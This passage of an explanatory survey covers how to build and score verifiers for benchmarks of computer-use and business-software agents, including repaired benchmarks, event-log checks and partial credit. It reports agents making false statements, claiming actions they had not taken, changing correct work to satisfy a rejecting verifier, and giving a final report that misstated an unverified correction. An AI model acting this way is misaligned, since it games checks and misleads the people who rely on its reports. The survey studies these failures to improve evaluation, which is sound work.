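To estimate both kinds of error, a builder should sample passes as well as failures and hide the verifier's verdict from the reviewers. The sample also has to be large enough. If 10 percent of passes were false, a random sample of 30 passes would contain no false passes about 4 percent of the time. Finding no errors in 30 passes therefore suggests that the false-pass rate is below roughly 10 percent, but can't show that it is close to zero.

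Language models can do some of the initial review. In the project described in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a model read the trajectories, verifier outputs, tests and reference solutions, and cited specific steps or files for each suspected error. People repaired the tasks and the team reran the agents, repeating the process until the set of tasks stopped changing, with 82 of the 100 candidates remaining.

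### Repairing a benchmark already in use

Many of these errors were found in WebArena after its publication. *WebArena Verified* (2025) presents a revised version based on an audit of all 812 tasks. The revision clarifies ambiguous requests and corrects verifiers that didn't match the requests. It also replaces searches for a piece of text with comparisons suited to each type of data, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. For tasks that change data, it checks the application's stored state.

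According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the benchmark now requires agents to return a structured reply that states the kind of work they did and its outcome, such as success or permission denied. In the original benchmark, an agent asked to retrieve data could pass by opening the right page, because the verifier checked only which page it had reached. The new verifier fails that run because the reply doesn't report a retrieval. Impossible tasks also have an explicit expected answer, so an agent can't pass them by doing nothing.

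These changes reduced false failures by about 11 percent for the one agent the team tested. The reduction may differ for other agents, and the figure doesn't measure how many false passes the changes removed.

The revised benchmark also records the network traffic between the browser and the application, so the team can rescore old runs after correcting a verifier, without running the agents again. Each result includes fingerprints of the verifier's code and the task data, which show which version produced the score. For business software, saving the tables before and after each run also allows rescoring and gives stronger evidence, because network traffic can show that the application accepted a payment, but not that a hidden rule changed the record afterwards.

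*Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces a computer-use agent, reports correcting 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels and replacing text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. WebArena Verified, by contrast, removed language-model judges altogether. Such judges can accept wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues describe a WebArena question about how long a journey takes, for which the correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for one part and 8 for the other, a total of 53, and the benchmark's judge accepted the answer. The same agent may get different scores on the two repaired versions, so a WebArena score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

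Repairs on this scale are not unusual. The engineers behind *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks.

### Verifiers written by machine

Writing and testing verifiers by hand takes time, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. The tests above still apply, but the results suggest that machine-written verifiers tend to have different errors from hand-written ones.

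Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents a task and its starting environment, but not the reference solution, and asked them to write a verifier. They measured how well the resulting verdicts agreed with those of official verifiers that had passed their tests, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A missing verdict counted as an error. On τ²-bench, seven ordinary coding agents running the same model scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Zhang and colleagues' own system, which adds instructions about the available evidence and a library of business rules, scored 0.79.

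The generated verifiers were often too strict. On 97 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks, the verifiers from Zhang and colleagues' system rejected a run that did nothing, but they accepted the reference solution on only 45 percent. In an airline task from τ²-bench, a customer with a basic-economy ticket wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy allowed her one free bag because she was a silver member, but the coding agent that wrote one verifier had never seen the policy. It assumed that basic economy included none, so its verifier rejected a correct booking with one free bag.

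Official verifiers, by contrast, were more often too lenient. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Zhang and colleagues found 158 suspected flaws that survived a second review, though they confirmed only some of them by running a test. Of the 158, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Near misses are therefore especially important for testing hand-written verifiers, and reference solutions and alternative routes for testing generated ones.

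*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the same trade-off in office software, using 97 tasks on Agent-Diff's replicas, where agents work through APIs. The model DeepSeek Flash either wrote a verifier program in advance or judged each end state afresh by querying the application. One comparison covered sets of records, such as all the files that belong in a folder, and included 99 wrong end states and 36 correct ones.

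| Method | Wrong end states accepted | Correct end states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance | 3.5% | 77.8% |
| New judgement each time | 31.7% | 98.6% |

The program caught far more mistakes but rejected over a fifth of the correct work. On the end states that agents reached naturally, the model's fresh judgements were better overall. Averaging the shares of correct states accepted and wrong states rejected gives 99.0 percent for the judgements and 92.1 percent for the programs. The programs were faster, with a median of 0.58 seconds per check compared with 20.69 seconds for the model. A builder could use a program for the main verdict and a model to pick out rejected runs for a person to review.

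Ning and colleagues also tested whether a verifier still works when the seeded data change. In one task, the agent must assign a garden plot to someone and keep the plot's initial status. One verifier stored "Active" as the required value because that was the plot's status when the model wrote the verifier. When the plot started as "Dormant" in a second version of the data, this verifier rejected runs that correctly kept "Dormant" and accepted one that wrongly changed it to "Active".

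Most programs avoided this mistake. Of 96 programs written by DeepSeek Flash, 89 judged every main test state correctly with the original data, and 83 did so after the change. For the larger DeepSeek Pro, the number fell from 83 to 81. The test is most useful for templates that a builder fills with several sets of values. If the invoice request says "pay the March invoice", the verifier should find that invoice in the starting data instead of always expecting INV-204. To test this, the builder can generate new data in which another invoice is the right one, then replay the old payment on INV-204, which the verifier should reject.

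A wrong verdict can do more harm if the agent receives it and continues working. In one of Ning and colleagues' runs, an agent correctly assigned two issues to the current backend team, but the program rejected the work. Told only that its work was not accepted, the agent moved the issues to the old team, and the program passed it.

Rana and Ivanov generate every part of a task from one mathematical description to prevent such mismatches, which they call artifact drift. On all 300 ERP-Bench tasks, replaying the reference solution earned full marks and doing nothing earned zero. The verifiers average about 56 checks on easy tasks and 123 on hard ones.

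They also accept different solutions. If two suppliers offer the same product at the same price and delivery time, the agent may order from either. The verifier checks that the orders satisfy the constraints and that their total cost is the lowest possible. Rana and Ivanov flag any run whose orders meet every constraint but cost less than the supposed minimum, because either the mathematical description is wrong or the verifier has a gap. When they find an error in the generator, they can correct it once and regenerate all the affected tasks.

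None of these tests can catch a business rule that the description gets wrong. A language model also compares the parts with each other and with the description, but it may miss an error that appears in all of them, because they still agree. Finding such an error takes someone who knows the work. The practitioners who helped build ERP-Bench spent about half of their time reviewing generated tasks.

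## Deciding whether to score the outcome, the process or both

Even a verifier that reads the stored data without error checks only the result of a run. The builder also has to decide whether the agent's steps should count and, if so, which ones.

### The case for scoring the outcome

Outcome scoring accepts any method that produces the right records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it "too rigid" to check for an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers didn't expect. Outcome scoring also lets evaluators fairly compare an agent that fills in a form with one that calls an API.

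An outcome check can be too narrow as well. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The agent failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. The booking record alone isn't enough to tell whether the airline would have accepted this solution, because that depends on the policy.

### What the stored data can miss

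Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages. If E_t is the state of the system at step t and A_t^W is what the agent writes, the next state is

E_{t+1} = T(E_t, A_t^W),

where T stands for the way the application updates its data. Reads and messages are missing from the equation because they don't change the state, so an opened salary record or a false statement to a customer leaves no trace in it. The order of two writes can also disappear, if the tables look the same either way.

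Suppose the company in the invoice task has two rules. A manager must approve any payment over $1,000 before the agent posts it, and the agent must not open payroll records. One verifier checks only the final state of the invoice, payment, approval and ticket. Another checks only that the agent searched for the customer, opened INV-204, got approval, saved the payment and closed the ticket, and it ignores any extra steps.

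| What the agent does | End-state check | Fixed-sequence check | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets approval and pays, but opens INV-204 from a link on the ticket | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Pays first and gets approval afterwards | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Takes every expected step, but the page loses the payment | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Does the whole task and also opens a payroll record | Pass | Pass | Fail |

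Neither verifier is right about all four runs. The payroll case gets past both, because only an explicit prohibition would catch it.

Cao and colleagues measured how often such problems occur in τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They used a language model to check runs for policy breaches, false statements, claims about actions the agent hadn't taken, ignored preferences and unanswered questions. Depending on the model tested, 27 to 78 percent of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes contained at least one such fault. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68 percent to 61, but with the faulty runs removed, Kimi led by 27 percent to 16.

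People reviewed all 131 faulty successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94 percent of them. Only 24 to 35 percent of the faults were actions that broke policy, and most of the others were wrong or unsupported statements. The result therefore supports checking replies at least as much as checking steps.

A count of violations can also exaggerate the problem. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had full marks on τ²-bench. One violation, sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, appeared in 128 of 140 Claude runs. It broke the test's protocol, but the customer may never have noticed.

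*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence for agents that use a browser. It attaches 3,057 policy rules to 375 tasks in GitLab, a shop's administration pages and the open-source CRM system SuiteCRM. An agent may have to ask before deleting a customer record, stay out of financial reports, or avoid inventing a bank account number. As in World of Workflows, one score counts all completed tasks and a second counts only those in which the agent broke no rule. Three agents completed 24.3 percent of the tasks on average, but only 15.0 percent without breaking a rule. The second score fell from 18.2 percent on tasks with one active rule to 7.1 percent on tasks with five or more, although tasks with many rules may also be harder in other ways.

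### CRM-Agent-Bench: six kinds of check

CRM-Agent-Bench combines outcome and process checks in a single verdict. Its agents call functions and never see a screen, so it is useful here as an example of scoring rather than of computer use. Banerjee and colleagues at Salesforce based its 555 tasks on five CRM applications developed with practitioners and on 22 families of public workflow examples. The tasks cover nine business areas, including retail, payments, travel and IT support. A language model plays the customer and replies to the agent for up to 30 turns.

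Each task uses only the checks that apply to it, from six families:

| Family | Condition | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent successfully called the required functions | 529 |
| Arguments | The calls contained the right values, such as the amount | 493 |
| Order | The calls came in the required order, though unrelated calls may come between them | 164 |
| Reply | The agent told the customer what it should have, according to a language model | 402 |
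| Final state | The stored data have the required values | 180 |
| Prohibitions | The agent used no forbidden function or argument and left protected records alone | 165 |

As in ThinkingBox, a single failed check fails the whole run. A forbidden call fails the run even if the system blocks it. An end-state check would not detect the attempt, because a blocked call leaves the end state unchanged.

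The weak point is that only 200 of the 555 tasks check the stored data, including those that protect particular records. The other 355 are scored on the agent's calls and replies, so unexpected damage can go unnoticed.

### The checkout that ran twice

The duplicated $15.50 checkout from the first section shows why the state checks matter. The customer wants to pay through PayPal. The agent must take the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. It must also tell the customer that the purchase earned 155 points, and the account must end with a balance of 155.

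Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of this on its first turn. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the functions hadn't returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier result. On a later turn it ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and another 155 points.

The action and argument checks passed because the agent made every required call with the right values. The order check passed because the four calls were in the right sequence, and the reply check passed because the agent correctly mentioned 155 points. Only the state check failed, because the balance was 310 instead of 155.

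The reply judge also made a mistake, which Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge: it reported no contradiction even though the agent had denied a payment that really took place. The state check detected the double charge only indirectly, through the loyalty points. In a similar task without points or any other state check, the remaining checks would probably have passed the run. A process rule allowing exactly one payment call would have caught the double charge directly.

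Grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 points for the four systems examined. Most of that difference came from the action check, which removed 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks from each system's count of successes. Some of those runs may have been acceptable, since an agent that finds the right fact through a different lookup also fails an action check.

More surprisingly, agents that failed tasks with explicit prohibitions had usually obeyed the prohibitions but done the permitted part of the job incorrectly. Sixteen systems attempted the 165 tasks of this kind, for a total of 2,640 runs. The agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2 percent of these runs but passed every check in only 66.8 percent. Of the 876 failed runs, 644 broke no prohibition.

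A model can achieve a high compliance rate by doing very little. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest rate, 95.2 percent, but it made the fewest calls per task and ranked 14th overall. On the 390 tasks without prohibitions, the average success rate was 82.1 percent. Those tasks differ from the ones with prohibitions, so the prohibitions themselves may not explain the gap in success rates.

### How stable the ranking is

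Banerjee and colleagues ran the benchmark three times. The table lists the five systems with the highest averages and the one with the lowest. Costs are for the first round at list prices.

| System | First round | Average of three rounds | Tasks passed in all three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.60% | 85.53% | 78.20% | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.70% | 83.29% | 73.47% | $191.00 |
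| GPT-5.5 | 81.26% | 82.76% | 74.77% | $92.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.98% | 82.58% | 75.14% | $71.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.62% | 81.80% | 72.43% | $51.59 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.32% | 63.12% | 52.43% | $2.14 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in every round, so its lead is fairly convincing. The order below it is less certain. The top eight systems were within 2.88 points of each other in the first round, and GPT-5.5 rose from joint fifth to joint second in the second. Individual task results varied more than the totals. Gemini passed 480 tasks in both later rounds, but the verdict on 30 tasks changed between them.

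The overall ranking also doesn't show differences between kinds of work. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56.35 percent across systems. Muse Glimmer 30B did best in that area but ranked 12th overall.

### OSWorld-Pro: scoring the steps of screen agents

CRM-Agent-Bench can compare an agent's function calls with a list, but a screen agent's clicks and screenshots are much harder to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for general desktop work on Linux by dividing 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. In one task, the agent prepares a quarterly business review by creating a workbook, adding totals, inserting a chart and later reusing the chart in a presentation. A check on the finished presentation would give the same zero to an agent that failed at the start and one that failed near the end.

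People labelled every step of a set of recorded runs with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels, which the team used to test language-model judges.

The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the annotators 94.1 percent of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, and independent human reviewers agreed with them 95.6 percent of the time. The judge was much worse at deciding whether a single step made progress. On that task it scored 74.7 on macro-F1, while the human reviewers scored 94.1. Macro-F1 measures agreement, giving "yes" and "no" labels equal weight.

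With this judge, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld, the older desktop benchmark. It would be a mistake to conclude that about 8 percent of its OSWorld successes involved bad steps. The two benchmarks differ in several ways:

| | OSWorld | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Mostly a single subgoal, 1.34 applications on average | 9.2 subgoals and 3.45 applications on average |
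| Evidence | Final files, settings and other data | Actions and screenshots from the whole run |
| Who decides | A script written for the task | A language model |
| Condition for success | The final result meets the script's conditions | The agent completed every subgoal that people considered feasible |

The lower score could come from harder tasks, a different standard of evidence or both. Only scoring the same runs both ways would isolate the effect of the scoring method. Opus 5 completed 85.6 percent of subgoals, which is a separate measure from the 75.7 percent score.

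OSWorld-Pro also counts a subgoal as complete if any step completed it. An agent could insert the chart, later delete it by accident and still keep the credit. For a business task, this method therefore can't replace a check of the final records.

Scoring the process is mainly useful for showing where an agent goes wrong. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions, which a pass alone would not have shown. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on it, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. Only 39.0 percent of clicks by the open model Minimax M3 made progress, compared with 89.0 percent for Opus 5, and Wang and colleagues found that Minimax often missed the button it was aiming for. A developer could use this information to decide what to fix first. However, the click figures depend on the judge's labels for progress,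 so small differences between models mean little.

### Event logs as evidence

A verifier can check many process rules without using a language model to interpret screenshots. If the application keeps an event log, a table recording who did what and when, the verifier can query it like any other stored data. For example, in a sample coding test from Anthropic, one state check looks for a blocked login in the security log.

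In the invoice task, the log from a correct run might contain these rows:

| Event | Type | Actor's role | Invoice | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | approval_requested | agent | INV-204 | 1,200.00 |
| 502 | approved | manager | INV-204 | 1,200.00 |
| 503 | payment_posted | agent | INV-204 | 1,200.00 |

This query counts payments on INV-204 that a manager had already approved:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
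FROM events AS a
JOIN events AS p
  ON a.invoice_id = p.invoice_id AND a.amount = p.amount
WHERE p.invoice_id = 'INV-204'
  AND p.type = 'payment_posted'
  AND a.type = 'approved' AND a.actor_role = 'manager'
  AND a.event_id < p.event_id;
```

The query should return 1. If the agent pays first and gets approval afterwards, the approval has the higher event number and the query returns 0. The end-state check in the earlier example passed that run, but with the log, an ordinary database check can test the order of events. The builder also has to list the new log rows among the expected changes, or a full state diff will report them as side effects.

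The log needs enough detail to check the rule. Without the amount, for example, the query above couldn't distinguish an approval for $1,200 from one for $12. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends recording the actor, the human role, the policy and its version, the time and a reference to the previous record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the minimum audit fields in AIMS, which is current guidance, cover the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

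A log doesn't show events that were never written to it, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends testing it against another record that the agent doesn't control. In a benchmark, that record can be the payments table, if the application writes to both the table and the log. Each new payment should then have a matching event in the log. The agent's login shouldn't have permission to edit the log or its own role.

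An access log, which records the pages a server sends, can catch an agent that opened a payroll record. It is weaker evidence that an agent followed a rule such as "read the refund policy before deciding". Kadu and colleagues explain that an access log can show that the server returned a page without proving that the agent was shown it. Even a record that the page reached the agent doesn't prove that the agent paid attention to the contents.

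Other rules depend on the meaning of text. A table of sent messages can show that the agent wrote to a customer, but a person or a language model has to interpret the messages to check a rule such as "disclose no identifying information". The log also doesn't record anything the agent does outside the application, such as pasting a customer's details into another website.

Finally, the rule itself may be badly designed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a company can faithfully document a control that is wrong. If the agent's account also has the manager role, the agent can approve its own payment and the query will still return 1. The verifier should therefore also check that the approver and the payer are different people or accounts.

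### Which steps to require

A step should affect the verdict only if the request or a stated policy requires or forbids it. The agent must be able to find the policy in its instructions or in the application. In the invoice task, the verdict should take into account the manager's approval and the ban on opening payroll records. It should not depend on whether the agent used the search box, because the company doesn't care how the agent finds the invoice.

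Anthropic applies much the same principle in a sample test for refunds. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed, but the agent must also verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and send a confirmation. A company could reasonably require each of these.

Some written rules shouldn't determine whether a run passes, though. According to *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), most of ST-WebAgentBench's original rules were shallow requirements about the order of filling in form fields. The paper uses rules closer to normal CRM practice, such as warning the user about an invalid value, but the warning must come directly before the agent enters the value. An agent that warned the user, scrolled down and then filled in the field would break this rule. If the company only wants the user to know before the record is saved, the verifier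 should test that instead.

The same applies to order. The approval must come before the payment, but the agent may close the ticket before or after paying unless a policy requires a particular order.

The builder can report everything else as diagnostic information, including the number of steps, repeated clicks, wrong records opened and time spent on impossible subgoals. It also helps to publish the completion rate with and without the required process rules, as Levy and colleagues do, and to list violations by rule. Readers can then distinguish an agent that pays without approval from one that formats its messages badly.

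## Giving partial credit, and why few tasks are completed in full

A benchmark's builder can score a task with partial credit, which rises with each check passed, or with full completion, which requires passing every check. The two scores are the same when a task has only one check, but they can differ widely on long tasks. In SaaS-Bench, which Shi and colleagues published in May 2026, the best model had a partial score of 43.9 percent and fully completed 3.8 percent of the tasks.

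### How SaaS-Bench builds and checks its tasks

Shi and colleagues host 23 business applications themselves, including the accounting tool BigCapital, the CRM system Twenty and the event ticketing tool Pretix. The 106 tasks come from six fields: business operations, healthcare, software, teamwork, agriculture and media. Seventy-four tasks need only text, while the other 32 also require the agent to take information from files such as photos or PDF invoices.

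Only 45 percent of the candidate tasks passed review. A domain expert first looked for requirements missing from the request, operations that the applications don't support, and work that no professional would do. A senior reviewer then accepted the task, rejected it, or sent it back with corrections. Reviewers also scored tasks on qualities such as realism and how precisely a program could check the result. Finally, people carried out each task by hand, ran the verifier on their work, and traced any failure to the person, the request, or the application.

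The agents work through Browser-Use, an open-source harness that gives them a screenshot and the page's structure. They choose from 22 actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling and saving notes to a file. They can't run JavaScript or access the databases. Every model has the same step and time limits. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, averaged 175 steps per task.

There are three kinds of check. State checks query an application's database or API, or look for a file that the agent should have created. Content checks extract text from a document and compare it with expected words or fields. For open-ended writing and images, a language model acts as judge. Each check has a weight w and a result c, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so for a task with N checks

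partial score = (w₁c₁ + … + w_N c_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N)

full completion = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_N.

The full completion rate can't exceed the average partial score, because a completed task adds 1 to both totals and an unfinished task adds nothing to the completion total. Apart from setting that limit, the partial score gives very little information about completion. An average partial score of 43.9 percent could come from an agent that finishes 43.9 percent of its tasks and scores zero on the rest, or from one that gets almost halfway through every task and finishes none.

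### The multiplication argument

Shi and colleagues explain the gap with a short calculation. If each of N checks passes independently with probability p, all of them pass with probability p^N. With p = 0.95 and N = 12, this is about 0.54, so an agent that gets 95 percent of the details right completes only about half of its tasks. A typical SaaS-Bench task has 10 to 20 checks, and agents pass far fewer than 95 percent of them. Shi and colleagues therefore call near-zero completion rates "a mathematical inevitability".

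The benchmark's own results don't fit this argument. With p = 0.44, roughly the best model's partial score, and N = 12, the formula predicts a completion rate of 0.44^12, or about 0.005 percent. At that rate, an agent would complete one task in about 180 runs through all 106. Claude Opus 4.7 completed four of the 106, or 3.8 percent. The partial score is a weighted average and so only approximates p, but no reasonable adjustment would account for such a large difference. Even if every task had just five checks, the formula would predict 1.6 percent.

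One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of the checks on half of the tasks and 8 percent on the other half, so its average is still 44 percent. With 12 independent checks per task, it completes 0.8^12, or 6.9 percent, of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, which is 3.4 percent overall. This is close to the real figure, without assuming any link between the checks within a task. In general, if p is the chance of passing each check on a task and N is the number of checks, the average of p^N across tasks is at least as large as the Nth power of the average p, and the difference grows as the tasks become more unequal.

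SaaS-Bench's tasks vary in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 had a partial score of 65.2 percent in teamwork and 27.2 percent in healthcare. Average scores also fell from 65 percent on tasks with six or fewer checks to 27 percent on tasks with 18 or more.

The checks within a task are also linked, partly by design. The reviewers gave a task top marks for structure only if later steps used the results of earlier ones, and they flagged tasks whose steps an agent could do in any order. Linked steps make the tasks realistic as office work, but they conflict with the assumption that checks pass or fail independently. In one human resources task, three runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points from the same starting data. Shi and colleagues chose this example because the runs differ so much, but it shows many checks passing or failing together.

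On other benchmarks, too, agents complete more tasks than the formula predicts. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tests computer-use agents on 108 long desktop and web tasks with an average of 27.25 checks each. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8 percent and completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. The formula predicts less than one completed task in ten million for that partial score.

The most direct test used agents that call APIs and never see a screen. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models subtasks both singly and in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93 percent of the single subtasks and, excluding chains that no model passed, 74 percent of the 20-subtask chains. Multiplying the pass rates of the corresponding single subtasks predicted a chain pass rate 33 percentage points too low.

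This probably overstates how badly the formula fails, because a chain of 20 subtasks doesn't require 20 successes. The verifier checks only the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on. Successful runs of the longest chains used a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask.

### What remains of the argument

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly treats p^N as a baseline. When the formula describes steps instead of checks, one reason results can differ from it is that agents correct their mistakes. An agent that enters a wrong amount at step 40 and corrects it at step 60 still reaches the right end state. Links between errors can also make the result higher or lower than p^N.

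A longer task can also lower p itself. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model worked through chains of simple arithmetic. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, with the same first 24 steps. The model did worse on those shared steps in the longer version for 65 of 100 chains, better for 17 and equally well for 18. A builder who measures p on short tasks may therefore predict too high a completion rate for long ones, even though the SaaS-Bench calculation predicts too low a rate.

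A related baseline uses time instead of checks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. Doubling the length then squares the probability of success, so 80 percent becomes 64 percent. The essay also presents its model as a standard for comparison, without claiming that the failure rate is exactly constant.

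Part of the original argument holds even if the checks are not independent. Adding a requirement to a task can never raise the chance of completing it, and a single persistent error is enough to prevent completion. In OSWorld 2.0, completion fell towards zero on the longest tasks while partial scores stayed high. Shi and colleagues are also right that small gains in reliability can have large effects. Under the formula, raising p from 0.95 to 0.97 on a 12-check task raises completion from 54 to 69 percent. But this assumes that the gain applies to every check. If the agent fails on the same difficult form in every run, passing the other 11 checks more often does not raise the completion rate.

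### A bill dated one day early

In the task labelled bof_023, Claude Opus 4.6 had to process a $10,350 expense claim by approving it in the human resources system, entering a supplier, a bill and a payment in BigCapital, and recording the finished work in Twenty. The run earned 16 of 20 points, or 80 percent partial credit, but the task counted as a failure.

The agent saved the bill with the date 19 March 2026 instead of 20 March. It noticed the mistake at step 124 and opened the form to correct it. By step 165 it had recorded the payment and marked the bill as done, without checking whether the correction had worked. Its final message gave the date as 20 March, so a manager who relied on it would have no reason to look at the bill again.

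Failing the agent on this task is fair, since the task specified a date and the bill had a different one. Deducting two points for the bill also seems about right, because the amounts were correct and the payment settled the bill. Time-zone errors often shift dates by a day, so the builder should still confirm that the database stores 20 March when a person enters 20 March.

The other two lost points are harder to explain. Shi and colleagues write that the run failed two checks and that one of them, the check on the bill, reflects a genuine error by the agent. Their published results mark every other check as passed, so we can calculate that the second failure lost two points but can't tell which check it was. The result for the bill also includes an empty status field, so the date may not have been the bill's only problem.

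The cause of the second failure affects the full completion rate, because if the application or the verifier was at fault, the agent would have failed the task even with the right date. The paper lists 12 runs of this task by six models. None scored above 80 percent, and Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the same score as Opus. A faulty two-point check would produce these results, but ordinary mistakes could too, and the reviewers had carried out the tasks by hand to find faulty checks. Replaying a correct run and publishing the result of every check would settle the question.

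The example is therefore weaker evidence for the multiplication argument than it first appears. The wrong date was enough to prevent completion, but the task might have remained incomplete even if the date had been correct.

### A customer saved under the wrong name

In bof_032, one mistake affects several checks. The agent must set up records for Arcturus Digital, a software-consulting client, in Twenty and BigCapital, and create an event in Pretix. The task has 18 checks worth 33 points.

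BigCapital has one form for people and companies. To create a company customer, the user enters the company name and selects it as the display name. The agent typed the contact's name, Elena Vasquez, and struggled with the display-name menu for 12 steps. The menu offered only versions of her name, apparently because the company field was still empty. The agent selected "Elena Vasquez" and then filled in the company name.

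BigCapital saved the customer as a person named Elena Vasquez who belonged to Arcturus Digital. The agent attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to this customer. Later, the agent opened a balance report, saw "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" listed with the expected $55,000, and concluded that the accounting work was complete.

The verifier searched for a customer named Arcturus Digital and found none, so the agent lost one point. It lost another nine because the checks on the invoices, payment and balance also depended on finding this customer.

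| Part of the task | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Company and contact in Twenty | 4 | 4 |
| Sales opportunity marked as won | 2 | 0 |
| Company marked as a favourite | 1 | 1 |
| Follow-up tasks in Twenty | 4 | 0 |
| Customer named Arcturus Digital in BigCapital | 1 | 0 |
| Service items and deferred-revenue account | 3 | 3 |
| Invoices and payment for that customer | 6 | 0 |
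| That customer's balance | 3 | 0 |
| Check 13, missing from the published list | 3 | 0 |
| Event in Pretix | 6 | 0 |

The values for check 13 follow from the totals. The check probably concerns the journal entry, the one financial record that the other checks don't cover. If so, it may have failed because of the same mistake, which would then account for more than the 10 lost points that Shi and colleagues count. But some of those 10 points might have been lost anyway. Three of the nine models tested saved the customer as a company, and all three still made mistakes in the later financial records.

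Whether the verdict is fair depends partly on the wording of the request. The request mentions both a company and a named contact, and Shi and colleagues call it reasonable to fill in both sets of fields. Nothing on the form indicated that doing so would create a different type of customer. However, three models got it right, so an agent could discover the correct procedure. An accounts department would also want to correct an invoice made out to an employee instead of her employer.

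The first failed check is therefore fair if the request makes clear that the company is the customer. If the request was only for a customer record with Elena Vasquez and Arcturus Digital on it, the agent completed it, and the verifier is testing a BigCapital convention that the request didn't state.

The other nine lost points are harder to defend as a measure of how much work the agent did. The verifier reported the invoices as missing and the customer's balance as zero, although the invoices existed and the balance was $55,000. Editing one customer record might have fixed all of these errors. A better verifier would mark the customer's name wrong, find the record through its email address or company field, and then check the invoices linked to it. If those were correct, the run would earn 17 points instead of 8.

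Such a verifier should still give no credit for invoices billed to an unrelated company, which would be a much more serious mistake. In either case, the task remains incomplete because the agent also left out the event and the follow-up tasks.

### Weights and dependent checks

A weight should reflect how much a mistake matters, but the number of checks also affects the score. The expense task in bof_023 has three checks on one record in Twenty: that it exists, that its status is complete and that its text is correct. With equal weights, that record would count three times as much as a record with one check. The builder can avoid this by assigning points to each piece of work and then dividing them among its checks.

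Some mistakes deserve much more weight than others. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, penalizes leaking private information or exceeding a strict budget far more than a cosmetic error, so an agent cannot hide a dangerous action behind many routine successes. For OSWorld 2.0, two people complete each task and review whether the weights are balanced, and the builders confirm that each check represents real progress.

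Dependent checks can also cause the reverse of the problem in bof_032, where a later check passes even though an earlier requirement failed. In the invoice task from the first section, an agent could write off the $1,200 on INV-204 instead of recording the customer's payment. The invoice would then have no outstanding balance, so the balance check would pass. *WEAVE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls such points "phantom credit".

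WEAVE limits the credit for each part of a task to the lowest credit among that part and everything it depends on. *Interlock* (2026) multiplies instead. If mᵢ is 1 when condition i holds and 0 when it doesn't, and Dᵢ is the set of conditions that i depends on, the credit is

m̃ᵢ = mᵢ × ∏ m̃ⱼ, for every j in Dᵢ.

For pass-or-fail checks, the two rules give the same result. In the invoice task, the balance on INV-204 would count only if the payment was also correct.

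Such a rule lowers scores. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), another coding benchmark, the model GLM-5 scored 76.6 percent when dependencies counted and 83.6 percent when each condition was scored separately. Some of the lost credit was for correct code that depended on something incorrect.

A dependency rule wouldn't help the run in bof_032, because it would deliberately give the invoices no credit after the customer check failed. The builder therefore has to decide which dependencies are real. An agent that leaves a zero balance without a payment hasn't done the work, but one that creates a correct invoice under a badly named customer has done most of it. Dependencies can also arise by accident, when several checks use the same lookup.

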